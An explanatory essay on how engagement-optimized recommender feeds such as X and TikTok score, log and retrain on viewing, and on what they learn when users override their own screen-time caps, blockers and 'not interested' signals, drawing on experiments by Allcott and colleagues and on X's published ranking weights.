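# How recommender systems treat users' self-imposed limits and their lapses

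## Feeds, self-imposed limits and lapses

A recommender system is software that picks which items a person sees next from more material than anyone could look through. Such a system fills the feed that most large social and video apps open on. The common kind is an engagement-optimized recommender, which chooses and ranks content by predicted user actions such as watching, liking, replying and returning. Many people who use these feeds also set self-imposed limits, which are restrictions on their own later use, either on time or access or on what a feed may show. They set a daily time limit, install an app that blocks other apps, mute a word, or tell the feed that they are "not interested" in a subject. People often break such limits, and the recommender can continue recording while they do.

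Suppose a viewer caps a video app at 30 minutes a day in the phone's settings and marks sports-betting clips "not interested" when they appear. One night, the viewer overrides the cap and watches ten betting clips. We need to know what the system does with an ordinary evening's viewing before we can say what it should learn from this one.

### How the feed works

An engagement-optimized feed repeatedly gathers candidates, predicts actions, combines the predictions into a score, logs what the user does, and retrains on the log. Public knowledge of the details is patchy. *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (Engadget, 2026) reported that X, formerly Twitter, was the only major social network to have opened parts of its recommendation code, and that researchers did not find the release very useful for understanding how X works. X has since published more,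 including code that, according to Social Media Today, affects whether a post is visible in the feed. Evidence about other platforms comes mostly from company descriptions and engineering papers.

A platform first gathers candidate posts because it holds too many to score every one for every visit. X (2026) describes two sources of candidates in the notes to its code. One supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other is a model that turns the user's engagement history into a list of numbers, does the same for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and fetches the posts whose numbers match best. Past engagement therefore affects which posts are considered, even before scoring. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about X's August 2026 code, reports that a few thousand posts are gathered, 50 remain after scoring and 35 are shown.

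For each candidate, a model then estimates how likely the user is to take each action on a list. The May 2026 notes from X list fifteen actions, including liking, replying, watching the video, lingering, tapping "not interested" and blocking the author. By August the list had grown to about sixty. The undated *Introduction to the TikTok recommendation system* describes much the same predictions: how likely a user is to finish a video, skip it, share it or mark it "Not interested", and how long they will watch.

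The third step boils these predictions down to one number. X publishes the formula:

Score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Here P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability that this user will take action i, and wᵢ is the weight the company assigns to that action. Likes and replies have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. Mick's thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, on the code as of December 2026, gives a weight of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". If the model predicts a 10 percent chance of a like and a 0.1 percent chance of a "not interested" for a betting clip, those two terms add up to 0.0708 − 0.0557, or about 0.015. If the chance of a "not interested" doubles to 0.2 percent, the total falls to about −0.041 and the clip ranks lower.

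It is easy to misread that large negative number as a fine for each tap. As *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out, the weights multiply a guess about what this viewer will do next, and no count of past taps enters the formula. Earlier taps matter to the score only as far as they move the guess. Watching counts too, without any tap at all. In the August code each predicted second of attention added 0.004, so on the bare arithmetic an expected 30 seconds was worth 0.12, against 0.05 for a 10 percent chance of a like at that month's weight. (How the model scales its predictions could change that comparison in a live feed.)

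Next the user scrolls, and the system logs what happens. *KuaiRecV2* (2026), a benchmark for recommenders that train continually, lists the tracked behaviors as long view, like, follow, forward, comment, search, profile enter and "hate". *DIET* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a Chinese university and the video company Kuaishou, describes the usual record as a long list of features paired with a yes-or-no label for each action the model has to predict. If the user watches all ten betting clips through, each record would presumably have a "yes" for long view. None of the published lists has a label for watching something the user had meant to avoid.

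The last step is retraining. Zhang and colleagues describe models that take in billions of logged events a day. They divide the log into blocks of time and create each new version of the model by updating the previous one on the latest block. The update moves the predicted probabilities toward the labels, so a "yes" on a betting clip raises the prediction for similar clips and similar moments. How long one evening stays in the training data depends on the system. *DRanker* (2026), which describes the model that orders the Disney+ homepage, reports frequent retraining during the week on several months of engagement history. In a system built that way, a Thursday night could stay in the training data for several months.

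The retrained model then picks the clips that will produce the next log. Engineers know this feedback loop well, mostly as a problem with popular videos. *Soft Curriculum Learning for Optimizing Fresh and Generalized Recommendations* (2026) describes how recommending such videos generates ever more training data about them. The loop can also quickly affect a single account. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran automated test accounts on TikTok. One kind of account searched for sports betting, watched the first 25 results, and then scrolled through 200 videos in the main feed, watching every betting video in full and skipping the rest. Of those 200 videos, 89 were about betting, compared with three for an account that skipped everything.

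An outside audit of this kind cannot show whether recommendations changed because the model was retrained or because its inputs changed. In X's design, the user's recent actions are also an input to the model, so ten clips can change the next batch of predictions before any retraining.

### What the loop assumes

A model that predicted a high chance of the viewer watching betting clips late on Thursday would have been right. The problem, if there is one, comes after the prediction, when the system treats that chance as a reason to show the clips. TikTok does this when it adds up the predicted interactions and describes a higher score as "a closer match to your preferences".

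Economists use the term revealed preference for the assumption that people's choices show what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that platforms widely rely on this assumption when they model their users. In their example, a party guest empties a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. A platform that reasons like this host can also do harm despite good intentions, which is why Kleinberg and colleagues build a formal model in which the company's only goal is to make its users happy.

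There are good reasons for the assumption. People do mostly watch what they like, and few of them fill in surveys. In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta observe that likes, shares and watch time are abundant and easy to predict, and say that most recommendation platforms use such signals as a stand-in for what a user gets out of the content. Kleinberg and colleagues grant that refilling the salad bowl is fine. A self-imposed limit is interesting because the viewer chose it, just as they chose the clips.

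### Where people set limits

The 30-minute cap is a phone setting, separate from the platform. Apple's *Use Screen Time on your iPhone or iPad* describes daily limits, which reset at midnight, on an app or a category of apps, and a Downtime setting that blocks all but chosen apps during set hours. Android phones have Digital Wellbeing and Focus Mode, which *Student programming behavior with and without phone notification suppression* (2026) groups with Apple's tools.

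Other companies sell or give away blockers. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of 367 such tools. About 60 percent of the tools on Google's app store blocked apps, and about half of those for the Chrome browser hid or reduced distracting features, such as Facebook's newsfeed. Some tools show a warning message or make the user type out a phrase before going on, rather than blocking access (*State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, 2025).

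Deleting the app is the bluntest limit. If the person reinstalls it a month later, the platform may record a reactivation, meaning the return of a user it had counted as inactive. The platform doesn't run these outside tools, so it may never learn that a limit existed.

A video app may offer its own daily limit, or a reminder to take a break after a set number of minutes. Kleinberg and colleagues list enforced breaks, along with autoplay, among the design choices open to a platform. Because the same company runs both the timer and the feed, it could in principle link a user's override of the limit or reminder to the clips that followed, though this doesn't show that any company does so.

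Viewers set limits on content when they tap "not interested", mute words or block accounts. These are all negative feedback, meaning explicit signals against content, but they can work in very different ways. X removes posts that contain a user's muted words, or that come from accounts the user has blocked or muted, before scoring. This is a hard filter, because no amount of predicted engagement can bring the post back. X's scoring formula treats "not interested" as one more predicted action, with a negative weight. This down-weighting lowers an item's score, but enough predicted engagement can outweigh it. TikTok says that after a "Not interested" tap it will "limit how much of that content we recommend", which sounds more like down-weighting than removal, though TikTok does not explain the mechanism.

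Some users skip videos quickly on purpose, instead of using the buttons, to influence what the feed leaves out. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) call this intentional implicit feedback in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, which draws on interviews with 34 users of apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. A system that logs only the skip probably could not distinguish this feedback from boredom.

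### Lapses, lifted limits and feed relapse

A lapse is an act that breaks a self-imposed limit the user has not decided to give up. The viewer lapsed twice on Thursday, first by tapping the button that Apple labels "Ignore Limit" to go past the cap, and then by watching the clips that the "not interested" taps were supposed to keep away. On Friday morning both limits were still in place and the viewer still wanted them.

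Lifting a limit is a considered decision to end or loosen it. Suppose the same viewer decides on a Sunday afternoon that 30 minutes is too little now that a cooking course posts its lessons on the app, and raises the cap to an hour. Watching for 50 minutes on Monday is then within the limit. Apple lets users delete an app limit at any time, so the phone will often show an override after a lapse and a changed setting after a limit is lifted. These records are only a rough guide, though. Someone who deletes a limit at one in the morning to watch the next video and restores it at breakfast has still lapsed.

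Feed relapse is a change in the feed rather than in the user's behavior. It occurs when a rejected topic returns after the user engages with it again. The idea comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who tested for it by copying accounts. In the cooking runs, for example, they built up an account's taste for cooking videos, cloned its history into new accounts, and had the clones skip everything for 200 videos. Then one clone went back to watching cooking videos while its twin kept skipping. They defined a relapse as the first clone receiving significantly more videos on the topic than its twin. The comparison is necessary because a feed's contents drift even when the user doesn't resume watching.

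A feed relapse could follow a real change of mind rather than a lapse, in which case the user would be glad of it.

### Why anyone would tie their own hands

In behavioral economics, a commitment device is an arrangement by which a person makes their own later choice harder or impossible. Lukoff and colleagues give the example of someone who resolves to spend 30 minutes a day on Facebook and installs a browser extension that locks them out when the time is up. Some devices are easier to override than others. A user can dismiss Apple's limit with a tap, while Freedom, a program that blocks websites on a computer, can block them with no override.

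Present bias means giving immediate rewards more weight than one gives them when planning ahead. On Monday, the viewer would rather sleep on Thursday night than watch clips. At half past eleven on Thursday, the clips are available immediately and sleep is still some way off, so the viewer prefers the clips, although neither the clips nor the sleep has changed.

Naive users do not foresee their own lapses, so they may set no limit, or set one believing they will never override it. Sophisticated users foresee their lapses and plan around them. Kleinberg and colleagues take these terms from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In *Screen Time*, a post on Apple's support forum, Jamie asks how to remove the "Ignore Limit" button because it is "too easy" to tap. This is a sophisticated request because Jamie has seen the limit fail and wants a firmer one.

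### The trouble with Thursday

Unless it is designed to handle lapses differently, the recommender treats Thursday's viewing as a sign of interest. It logs ten long views, raises its predictions for betting clips, and shows more of them on Friday, when the viewer has another 30 minutes and again intends to avoid the subject. The earlier "not interested" taps lower those predictions, by an amount that depends on how much weight the platform gives them.

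Disregarding the whole night instead would hold the viewer to the limit even if they had deliberately dropped it. For example, the viewer might have started a job with a sports broadcaster on Wednesday and now need to follow betting news. The ten clips, the ten long views and perhaps even the tap on "Ignore Limit" would look exactly the same in the records. Other interpretations fall between these two. Thursday's viewing might show that the viewer is drawn to betting clips but would rather not be, which is a reason to show fewer of them. It might also show only that the cap is too easy to override, which is not evidence about the viewer's interest in betting.

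## Evidence that people try to bind themselves against feeds, and often lapse

The viewer with the 30-minute cap is invented. What a recommender learned from a lapse would hardly matter if few people set limits, or if the limits usually held. To study whether people set limits and keep to them, several teams of economists and psychologists have given volunteers timers, blockers or pauses and recorded their phone use.

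Many people say they want to use their phones less. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) surveyed 1,933 American adults with Android phones in the spring of 2020. About 42 percent thought they used their phone the right amount, and almost nobody thought they used it too little. The rest thought they used it too much and, on average, wanted to cut their use by 34 percent. Fewer people were interested in setting limits, with 23 percent moderately or very interested and 34 percent not at all. Only 5 percent of those who took the first survey already had an app to limit their phone use.

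People want to change what they watch as well as how long they watch. When Lukoff and colleagues surveyed 606 American YouTube users, about half were trying to change how they used the site or planned to within a month. Roughly a third of the goals concerned how much people watched, and about half concerned what they watched, such as less comedy and more education. Nearly all the experiments below test limits on time or access, so they are better evidence about the viewer's 30-minute cap than about the "not interested" taps.

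### An offer of limits and an offer of money

Allcott and colleagues then ran an experiment with the people they had surveyed. They had recruited them through Facebook and Instagram ads that 3.3 million people saw and about 26,000 clicked. The ads did not hint that the study was about phone use. But people willing to install a tracking app and answer four surveys for $30 are not typical Facebook users, and the sample was younger, more educated and more female than the American population.

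The tracking app, Phone Dashboard, noted every five seconds which app was on the screen. The economists followed Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which participants spent 153 minutes a day at the start. (Browsers took 44 of those minutes, so "social media", as the paper's abstract and conclusion call this use, is a little loose.)

A random 60 percent of participants got a feature for setting a daily limit on each app. It was stricter than Apple's version, and changes took effect only the next day, so participants could not raise a limit for the current day. When the time ran out, the app closed. Most people could then "snooze" the limit and carry on after a delay of zero, two, five or 20 minutes, which the researchers assigned at random. A fifth of the group could not snooze.

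Setting a limit was optional and unpaid, but 89 percent of people set one tight enough to bind at some point. Over 12 weeks, the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, compared with people who never had the feature. In the last three weeks, well after the final survey, 78 percent still had binding limits. The economists also found that people would turn down an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, in a choice that had a small chance of being carried out for real.

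Uptake was probably this high partly because the surveys walked people through setting limits to match the use they had called ideal. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, that most major platforms and devices now have limit tools but people rarely use them, partly because they are deep in settings menus.

In a separate randomization, a quarter of the participants were offered money to cut back. For three weeks, they earned $2.50 for each hour they cut, up to $150. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent, during those weeks. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, their use was still 19 minutes a day below that of people who weren't offered money, and in the next three weeks it was 12 minutes below.

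### Telling temptation from habit

The experiment needed both offers because usage time alone can't distinguish habit from poor self-control. With a habit, using an app today raises the demand for it tomorrow. Someone with a self-control problem uses the app more today than they would have chosen in advance. The two can occur separately. For example, a person who reads the news every morning may have a strong habit and no regrets.

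The money tests for habit. Without one, people should go back to their old level of use as soon as the payments stop, and they didn't. But this alone cannot show that anyone was using the apps more than they wanted to. The limits test for that. They paid nothing and could only take options away, so a person who expected to stick to their plans had no reason to want them. (Some people may set a limit to please the researchers or by careless clicking, though 12 weeks of continued use makes that less likely here.)

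To put sizes on the two forces, Allcott and colleagues fit a model of demand. In its simpler version, daily use is

x = (ζs + ξ − p + γ) / (−η)

Here x is hours of use a day, s is a stock of past use that fades over time, and ζ is how strongly that stock raises current use. The person's underlying taste is ξ, the price of an hour is p, and η, a negative number, is how sharply use responds to price. Temptation, γ, counts only at the moment of use, and a person deciding in advance how much they would like to watch leaves it out.

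The bonus worked like a price of $2.50 an hour and cut use by 56 minutes, or 0.93 hours, so −η is 2.50 ÷ 0.93, about 2.68. The economists treat the limits as setting γ, which represents temptation, to zero. The limits cut use by 24 minutes, or 0.405 hours, in their first three weeks. Multiplying 0.405 by 2.68 gives a γ of $1.09, which means temptation raised use by as much as a discount of $1.09 an hour would have.

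Habit then magnifies the effect of temptation. The bonus effect faded from 56 minutes to 19 to 12, which implies that one extra minute a day in a three-week period adds about 0.34 minutes a day in the next period and 0.10 in the one after. These additions total about 0.49 over all later periods. Because they also feed the habit, the full multiplier is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.49), or nearly two. Permanently removing temptation would therefore cut use by about 48 minutes a day rather than 24. This is the paper's headline estimate, equal to 31 percent of the original 153 minutes.

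The 31 percent is an extrapolation, and one result is hard to reconcile with it. Under the model, the limits should have cut use by more and more as the habit faded, but the effect fell from 24 minutes a day to 19 by the last week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that fading motivation may have outweighed the fading habit. But the estimate also treats the limits as eliminating temptation, which makes it too low because people kept snoozing them. Most of the alternative assumptions the economists tried gave larger figures.

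Participants also varied widely around the average. By the 2026 brief's figures, self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22 percent of them and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. If the overall estimate is roughly right, participants would have turned down in advance close to a third of the time they spent on the apps. Engagement logs don't distinguish that time from the rest.

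Participants predicted most of this. Before each forecast, the economists reminded people of their recent use and offered them $1 or $5 for a guess within 15 minutes of their actual use. People with neither the limits nor the bonus still underestimated their use by about six minutes a day, or 4 percent. In the model, that means they underestimated their own temptation by about a quarter, so they were much closer to sophisticated users than to naive ones.

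### How limits give way

People who foresee temptation may still give in to it. Lukoff and colleagues cite a study in which people who tried to resist using media reported failing 76 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for smoking or drinking.

If participants in the 2020 experiment had kept to every limit they set, their daily use would have fallen by about 53 minutes from its starting level. It actually fell by 22 minutes, roughly 40 percent of that, even though most people had to wait before overriding a limit or couldn't override it at all. Allcott and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to snoozing. About 4 percent of the group switched the limits off permanently, an option the researchers had included so that people would not delete the whole app.

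Phone Dashboard recorded which app was open but not what it was showing, so the missing 31 minutes should not be read as a measure of lapses. The data cannot distinguish someone who snoozed a YouTube limit to finish a dishwasher repair video from someone who snoozed it to watch clips they had resolved to avoid.

The limits also raised use of other apps on the phone by 12 minutes a day, about half the time they had saved, and participants reported spending roughly four extra minutes a day on other devices. A platform looking only at its own log would see a user cutting back, but not the partial move to an app without a limit. The people who were paid to cut back showed no detectable shift to other apps, and the economists don't explain the difference.

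Limits can reduce phone use even when users can easily override them. Hoong (2019), in *The Behavioral Economics of Social Media*, recruited 629 American iPhone users for a six-week trial and encouraged about half of them to set limits with Apple's Screen Time. Hoong told these users that they could ignore a limit for 15 minutes or for the rest of the day. Eighty-three declined to set any, perhaps a quarter of those asked. Setting limits nonetheless led to significantly less phone and Facebook use, and the fall in Facebook use lasted for at least a month. The trial's public summary doesn't give the sizes of these effects. Hoong also asked participants for screenshots of their limits to hold them accountable, a check that ordinary iPhone users don't have.

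Other people keep a limit but make it easier. Kovacs and colleagues studied this with HabitLab, a tool that tried interventions of different difficulty on its users. According to Lukoff and colleagues' summary of the work, users tend to start with difficult interventions and drift toward easy ones, while always expecting to return to the difficult ones. This is hard to classify as either a lapse or a lifted limit, because the user has loosened the setting but intends to tighten it again soon.

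The highest dropout came in a trial of a much broader block. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, asked American and Canadian iPhone users to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks, leaving only calls and texts. Of the 467 people who agreed, 266 set up the block and 119, about a quarter of those who agreed, kept it running for at least ten of the 14 days. Compliance was this low even though the blocking app, Freedom, had a locked mode that prevented users from turning off the block within the app.

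At the outset, 83 percent of the volunteers described themselves as motivated to use their phones less, and 79 percent felt highly capable of it. Their pay didn't depend on keeping the block, so the trial reflects private resolutions better than one that rewards success. It is less informative about limits on feeds, because the block also took away maps, banking and everything else that needs a connection, and some people presumably gave up because they needed those services rather than because they were tempted.

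Average screen time in the group that blocked first fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. Two weeks after the block ended, it had risen to 265, reversing about two-thirds of the reduction. Participants had signed up for only two weeks, so they were not breaking a commitment when their use rose again. Castelo and colleagues also found that participants who finished the study had started with better mental health and attention than those who dropped out, so the dropouts may well include people who most needed the help.

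### How firm a limit should be

Lukoff and colleagues interpret earlier research as showing that stricter tools generally cut screen time more, but that people can get frustrated with a tool that is too strict and abandon it. Their app, SwitchTube, is meant to avoid this trade-off by letting users switch between two versions of YouTube. Few studies test the trade-off directly. Of the 32 studies in the 2026 review *Digital Behavior Change Interventions for Digital Overuse*, five used friction (small obstacles to use) and four used blocking or removal.

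The randomly assigned snooze delays in the 2020 experiment could provide a good test, because everyone in that part of the study had the same kind of limit and only the difficulty of overriding it varied. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues list a comparison of the delays as forthcoming work with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer. They also explain that a short delay might be enough because a person who has to wait is deciding about viewing a few minutes away, which is less tempting. If temptation fades that quickly, a two-minute delay could prevent many of the lapses that a lockout would, while still allowing the dishwasher repair.

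Research on the app one sec offers some support for this. When users try to open an app they have chosen to avoid, one sec shows a message, imposes a short wait, and then lets them turn back. *Boosting digital agency through a self-nudge app*, a dissertation, describes a six-week field study with 280 users. On average, they backed out of 36 percent of their attempts to open the app they had chosen to avoid. TIME reported that users were also trying to open it less often by the end of the six weeks.

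People went ahead after the pause about 64 percent of the time. Some no doubt had a good reason to, and the pause leaves that judgment to them. The users had installed one sec because they wanted to cut back, and its makers helped develop the research version, so the result may not hold if a phone maker turns on a pause for everyone.

Bettega, Crosetto and colleagues (2024) compared hard and soft limits, though in a risk-taking game rather than on a feed. Their 1,527 participants matched the clients of a large gambling company. Asking people to set a limit reduced their risk-taking even when the limit turned out not to be binding, and hard limits reduced it only slightly more. However, strict blockers seem to lose users who get fed up with them, and an online game gives people little time for that to happen.

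How strict a limit is may matter as much as how hard it is to break. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a week-long German trial in which some people gave up their smartphones entirely and others cut their use by an hour a day. Both groups reported better life satisfaction and less depression and anxiety than a group that changed nothing, but four months later the benefits were stronger and steadier among those who had only cut down. Participants reported their own phone use, and such reports are unreliable.

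A limit can also be too generous. Nesi's *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes ten experiments by Silverman, Srna and Etkin. In one, nearly 300 adults used TikTok for two days, then set a limit with the app's own tool and used it for two more. Only the 29 percent who picked the lowest option, 40 minutes a day, reduced their time on the app. The most common choice was 60 minutes, though most people who picked it had been using TikTok for much less than that.

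The same researchers then ran controlled versions with more than 3,000 people, who had five or six minutes to divide between something fun, such as browsing Pinterest, and dull paid work. Setting a limit on the fun mostly made no difference or increased the time spent on it. Participants seem to have treated the limit as a budget and felt free to use whatever was left. Very low limits, of 10 to 40 seconds, did reduce the time. In one experiment, 51 percent of people thought their limit had helped, and only 8 percent realized it had made them spend longer.

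A few minutes in a laboratory are a poor substitute for months with a feed, and the TikTok test had no comparison group without limits. These results also needn't conflict with the 2020 experiment, in which surveys steered people toward limits that matched their ideal use, usually below their actual use, and Phone Dashboard closed the app when time ran out. Silverman and colleagues mostly tested reminders, often set well above the time people would have spent anyway. A viewer with a 30-minute cap who would otherwise have stopped after 20 might watch ten more minutes of clips without breaking any limit, and the recommender would record those minutes as interest too.

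### Whether people are better off

All these trials measure minutes of use because phones record them easily. The evidence that limits make people happier is much weaker than the evidence that they cut use. In the 2020 experiment, the limits improved people's scores on a questionnaire about addictive phone use, but their effect on overall well-being was 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. The bonus, which cut use by much more, raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. This gain came mainly from better concentration, with no significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

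*Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* reports similarly mixed results for Wellspent, an app that shows a full-screen prompt when people reach limits they set. In a randomized trial, its users spent less time on the apps that troubled them most and scored better for problematic smartphone use in general. They did not score significantly better for problematic social media use or for confidence in their ability to control it.

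Castelo and colleagues report larger benefits from blocking mobile internet, with effects of 0.46 for well-being, 0.57 for mental health and 0.24 for sustained attention. These figures include people who didn't keep the block on. Each is the average change divided by how much the changes varied from person to person, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.09. Participants also knew that the study was about smartphones and well-being, and some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. That is less of a worry for attention, which the researchers measured with a task in which participants pressed a key when they saw pictures of cities but not mountains.

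How people use the time they spend off their phones also matters. In *From Distraction to Dedication*, Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell tested an app that rewarded university students for leaving their phones alone in class. The students focused better and attended more, but they spent less time studying outside class, and any gain in their grades was not statistically significant.

People who watch more than they intended can still be glad to have the app. Under simplifying assumptions, Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs each person about $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American social media users. They compare this with estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users, beyond what they pay for it.

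## What a recommender records when a user sets a limit

The researchers who ran these trials knew which limits people had set, but a feed company often doesn't. Whether and how a limit appears in the company's own log depends mostly on who enforces it.

### Blocks from outside

The viewer's 30-minute cap is an iPhone setting. Apple's developer documentation describes how an approved blocking app can cover other apps with a "shield" screen. The phone notifies the blocking app when the user has spent the allotted time, but Apple documents no equivalent notice for the covered app. If Apple's own limits work the same way, the video app would record the cutoff at 30 minutes as an ordinary exit, as if the viewer had switched to email, and a tap on "Ignore Limit" as an ordinary return.

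On Android, by contrast, an app may be able to detect that it has been paused. Digital Wellbeing's timers appear to work by "suspending" an app, which stops its screens from opening and hides its notifications. According to Google's developer reference, the system sends the suspended app a notice, and the app can also check its own status. A video app could therefore log the suspension, but it might not be able to identify the cause, because an employer's phone-management software can suspend apps too. No large feed company appears to have said whether its app uses the notice.

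Many blockers from other firms cover the screen or cut the connection without suspending the blocked app, and the app gets no notice. A browser extension that hides a newsfeed could leave a more misleading record. If it hides posts after the page has loaded, the server has already sent them, and its log may show that the user received 50 posts and ignored every one.

Deleting an app can leave a clearer trace. Google's analytics kit for app makers automatically logs when a user removes an app from an Android phone. But the entry is the same whether someone deleted a video app to get more sleep or to make room for photos.

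### Kept limits leave no data

Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after allowing for everything they observed. The usual example is an income survey that high earners tend to skip. The average of the answers received is too low, and sending the survey to more people doesn't correct this.

When a user sets a limit, a recommender can end up with records only of the times the user broke it. Suppose a viewer sets a blocker that closes the video app at eleven every night. Over a month, they keep to it on 27 nights and override it on three, watching ten betting clips each time. The late-night log then contains 30 long views from those three nights and nothing from the other 27. The viewer lapsed on only one night in ten, but every late-night record comes from a lapse. Another month of data would add more lapses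 but still no record of the nights when the viewer kept to the limit.

This can be reasonable. A recommender usually has to choose a clip for someone who has already opened the app, and the three nights are decent evidence about what to show on a fourth. The 27 empty nights matter for other decisions, such as whether to send a notification at a quarter past eleven. They are the best evidence of whether the viewer would welcome one, but the platform can't distinguish them from nights when the viewer was at the cinema.

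A daily cap loses less information, because it hides only the viewing above the limit. Suppose that without a cap a viewer would watch for 20 minutes on four days of the week and 60 minutes on the other three, for a total of 260 minutes. With a 30-minute cap that they never break, the total is 170. A statistician who knew about the cap would read each 30 as "at least 30", but if the platform's data doesn't include the cap, the viewer's interest would appear to have fallen by about a third.

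Recommender researchers have long worked on a related gap. *Correct and Weight* (2026) deals with systems that learn from clicks, purchases and likes, where the records show what a user chose but not what they disliked. A common shortcut is to sample items that the user never touched and train on them as if the user had rejected them. Some of those are items the user would have liked, so the paper corrects the sample. Corrections of this type usually start from a mixture:

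Untouched items = π × (items the user would like) + (1 − π) × (items the user would not)

Here π is the share of untouched items that the user would like. With an estimate of π and a sample of what the user likes, the system can subtract that share from the untouched items and train on what remains. *Correct and Weight* also gives uncertain cases less influence, to limit the effect of probable mistakes.

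That correction makes sense when a user never came across an item, but it has no category for a clip that the user would watch but has arranged not to see. It would probably group the clip with items the user would like. That prediction is accurate, but it could make the feed more likely to offer the clip.

### How a return gets counted

Companies also keep simpler statistics on who uses their apps. Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, has published that it counts a learner who returns after seven to 29 days away as "reactivated", and one who returns after 30 days or more as "resurrected". Feed companies mostly don't publish their definitions, but any count of this kind requires a cut-off in days and can be made without knowing why the user was away.

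Suppose a viewer deletes a video app for five weeks and then reinstalls it on a bad night. By Duolingo's definitions, the five weeks of restraint would make the viewer a dormant user, and the lapse would make them a resurrected one. If a team's target is more returning users, the lapse counts toward that target.

Many returns aren't lapses. A participant who kept to Castelo and colleagues' two-week block, and used social media only on their phone, would have become a reactivated user because the trial had ended. The category correctly records that users came back, but it doesn't show how many had changed their minds about staying away.

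### What happens to a mute on X

When a user mutes a word or taps "not interested", the platform applies the control and so has a record of it. X is the best-documented case. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates the first release of the current code to January 20, after Elon Musk promised updates every four weeks with notes on the changes. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that the August release made the public code ten to 15 times bigger and added the weights for different signals.

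The May notes from X list ten filters that run before scoring. One removes posts with muted words, and others remove duplicates, posts older than a set limit and the user's own posts. X therefore uses muted words to decide which posts are eligible for scoring.

This hard filter matches words literally, so a viewer who mutes "betting" could still get a clip captioned "Saturday's picks" with the odds on the screen. The mute may also not lower the model's estimate of the viewer's interest in betting, because muting a word was not among the fifteen actions that the model predicted in May. The viewer can't react to posts that the filter removes, so the old estimate stays largely uncorrected. If the viewer unmuted the word for one night, the feed could presumably show about as much betting content as it did before the mute.

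When a user mutes an account on X, the filter removes everything from that account. X's model also predicts how likely the user is to mute the author of each remaining post. It can only learn to do this from past mutes, so muting one betting tipster could lower the scores of others. Blocking works the same way.

Other companies describe a similar combination without publishing the code. According to Meta's *Instagram Threads Feed AI system*, tapping "Hide" on Threads removes the post and "also helps to limit similar content". Removing the post is a hard filter, and limiting similar content sounds like down-weighting, though Meta doesn't give the rule. On X, another filter already removes posts that the user has seen, so a "not interested" tap is useful for its effect on other posts.

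### The weights and how to read them

Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists the weights that X published on August 13. A reply has a weight of 5. The figures for a like and the main negative actions are below, next to those Mick found in early December.

| Predicted action | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
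| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

Business Insider's figures for August, reported by Social Media Today, are the same after rounding. But these accounts all draw on the same files, so their agreement shows that people copied the numbers correctly. It is weaker evidence that the live feed uses them.

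*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) shows why that matters. Bekavac and Mayer examined the 2025 version of X's older public code, roughly 615,000 lines, tracing each decision back from the finished feed to whatever produced it. At 13 points they could go no further because the code relied on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. Even the numbers they could see were not always reliable. For example, the code multiplied the scores of posts from accounts the user didn't follow by 0.75, but X's live settings could replace that figure. They also note that, more generally, outsiders can't confirm that published code is the code that runs. The August 2026 release fills some of these gaps because it includes the weights, but it can't solve that last problem.

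The weights in X's August release apply to predictions, not to counts of reports and likes. Readers quickly divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, so X's engineers added a comment to the code the next day to correct them. According to Antipov's account of the comment, the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so a report needs a very large weight to affect the score.

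If a report is a thousand times less likely than a like, its weight of −234 subtracts 0.234 times the probability of a like from the score, while the like term adds 0.5 times that probability. Averaged over all posts, the report term is therefore less than half the size of the like term.

Rarity may also explain why the penalty for a predicted block is smaller than the one for a predicted mute. The smaller penalty doesn't make blocking the weaker choice, because the filter removes all of a blocked person's posts regardless of the weight.

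Between August and December, the weight of "not interested" grew by 29 percent, while the weight of a like grew by 42 percent. Mick presents this latest change as a larger penalty for "not interested", but the penalty fell relative to likes. In August, one percentage point of predicted "not interested" offset about 86 points of predicted liking, and in December it offset about 79. The weights for mutes, blocks and reports didn't change, so they fell even further relative to likes. Other weights have changed too, so this comparison alone can't show whether rejected topics became more common in anyone's feed.

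### One clip, scored

Take a betting clip for which the model predicts a 10 percent chance of a like, a 2 percent chance of a reply and a 0.1 percent chance of a "not interested". With the August weights, and ignoring every other action, the score is

0.10 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 5 − 0.001 × 43.2 = 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.043 = 0.107

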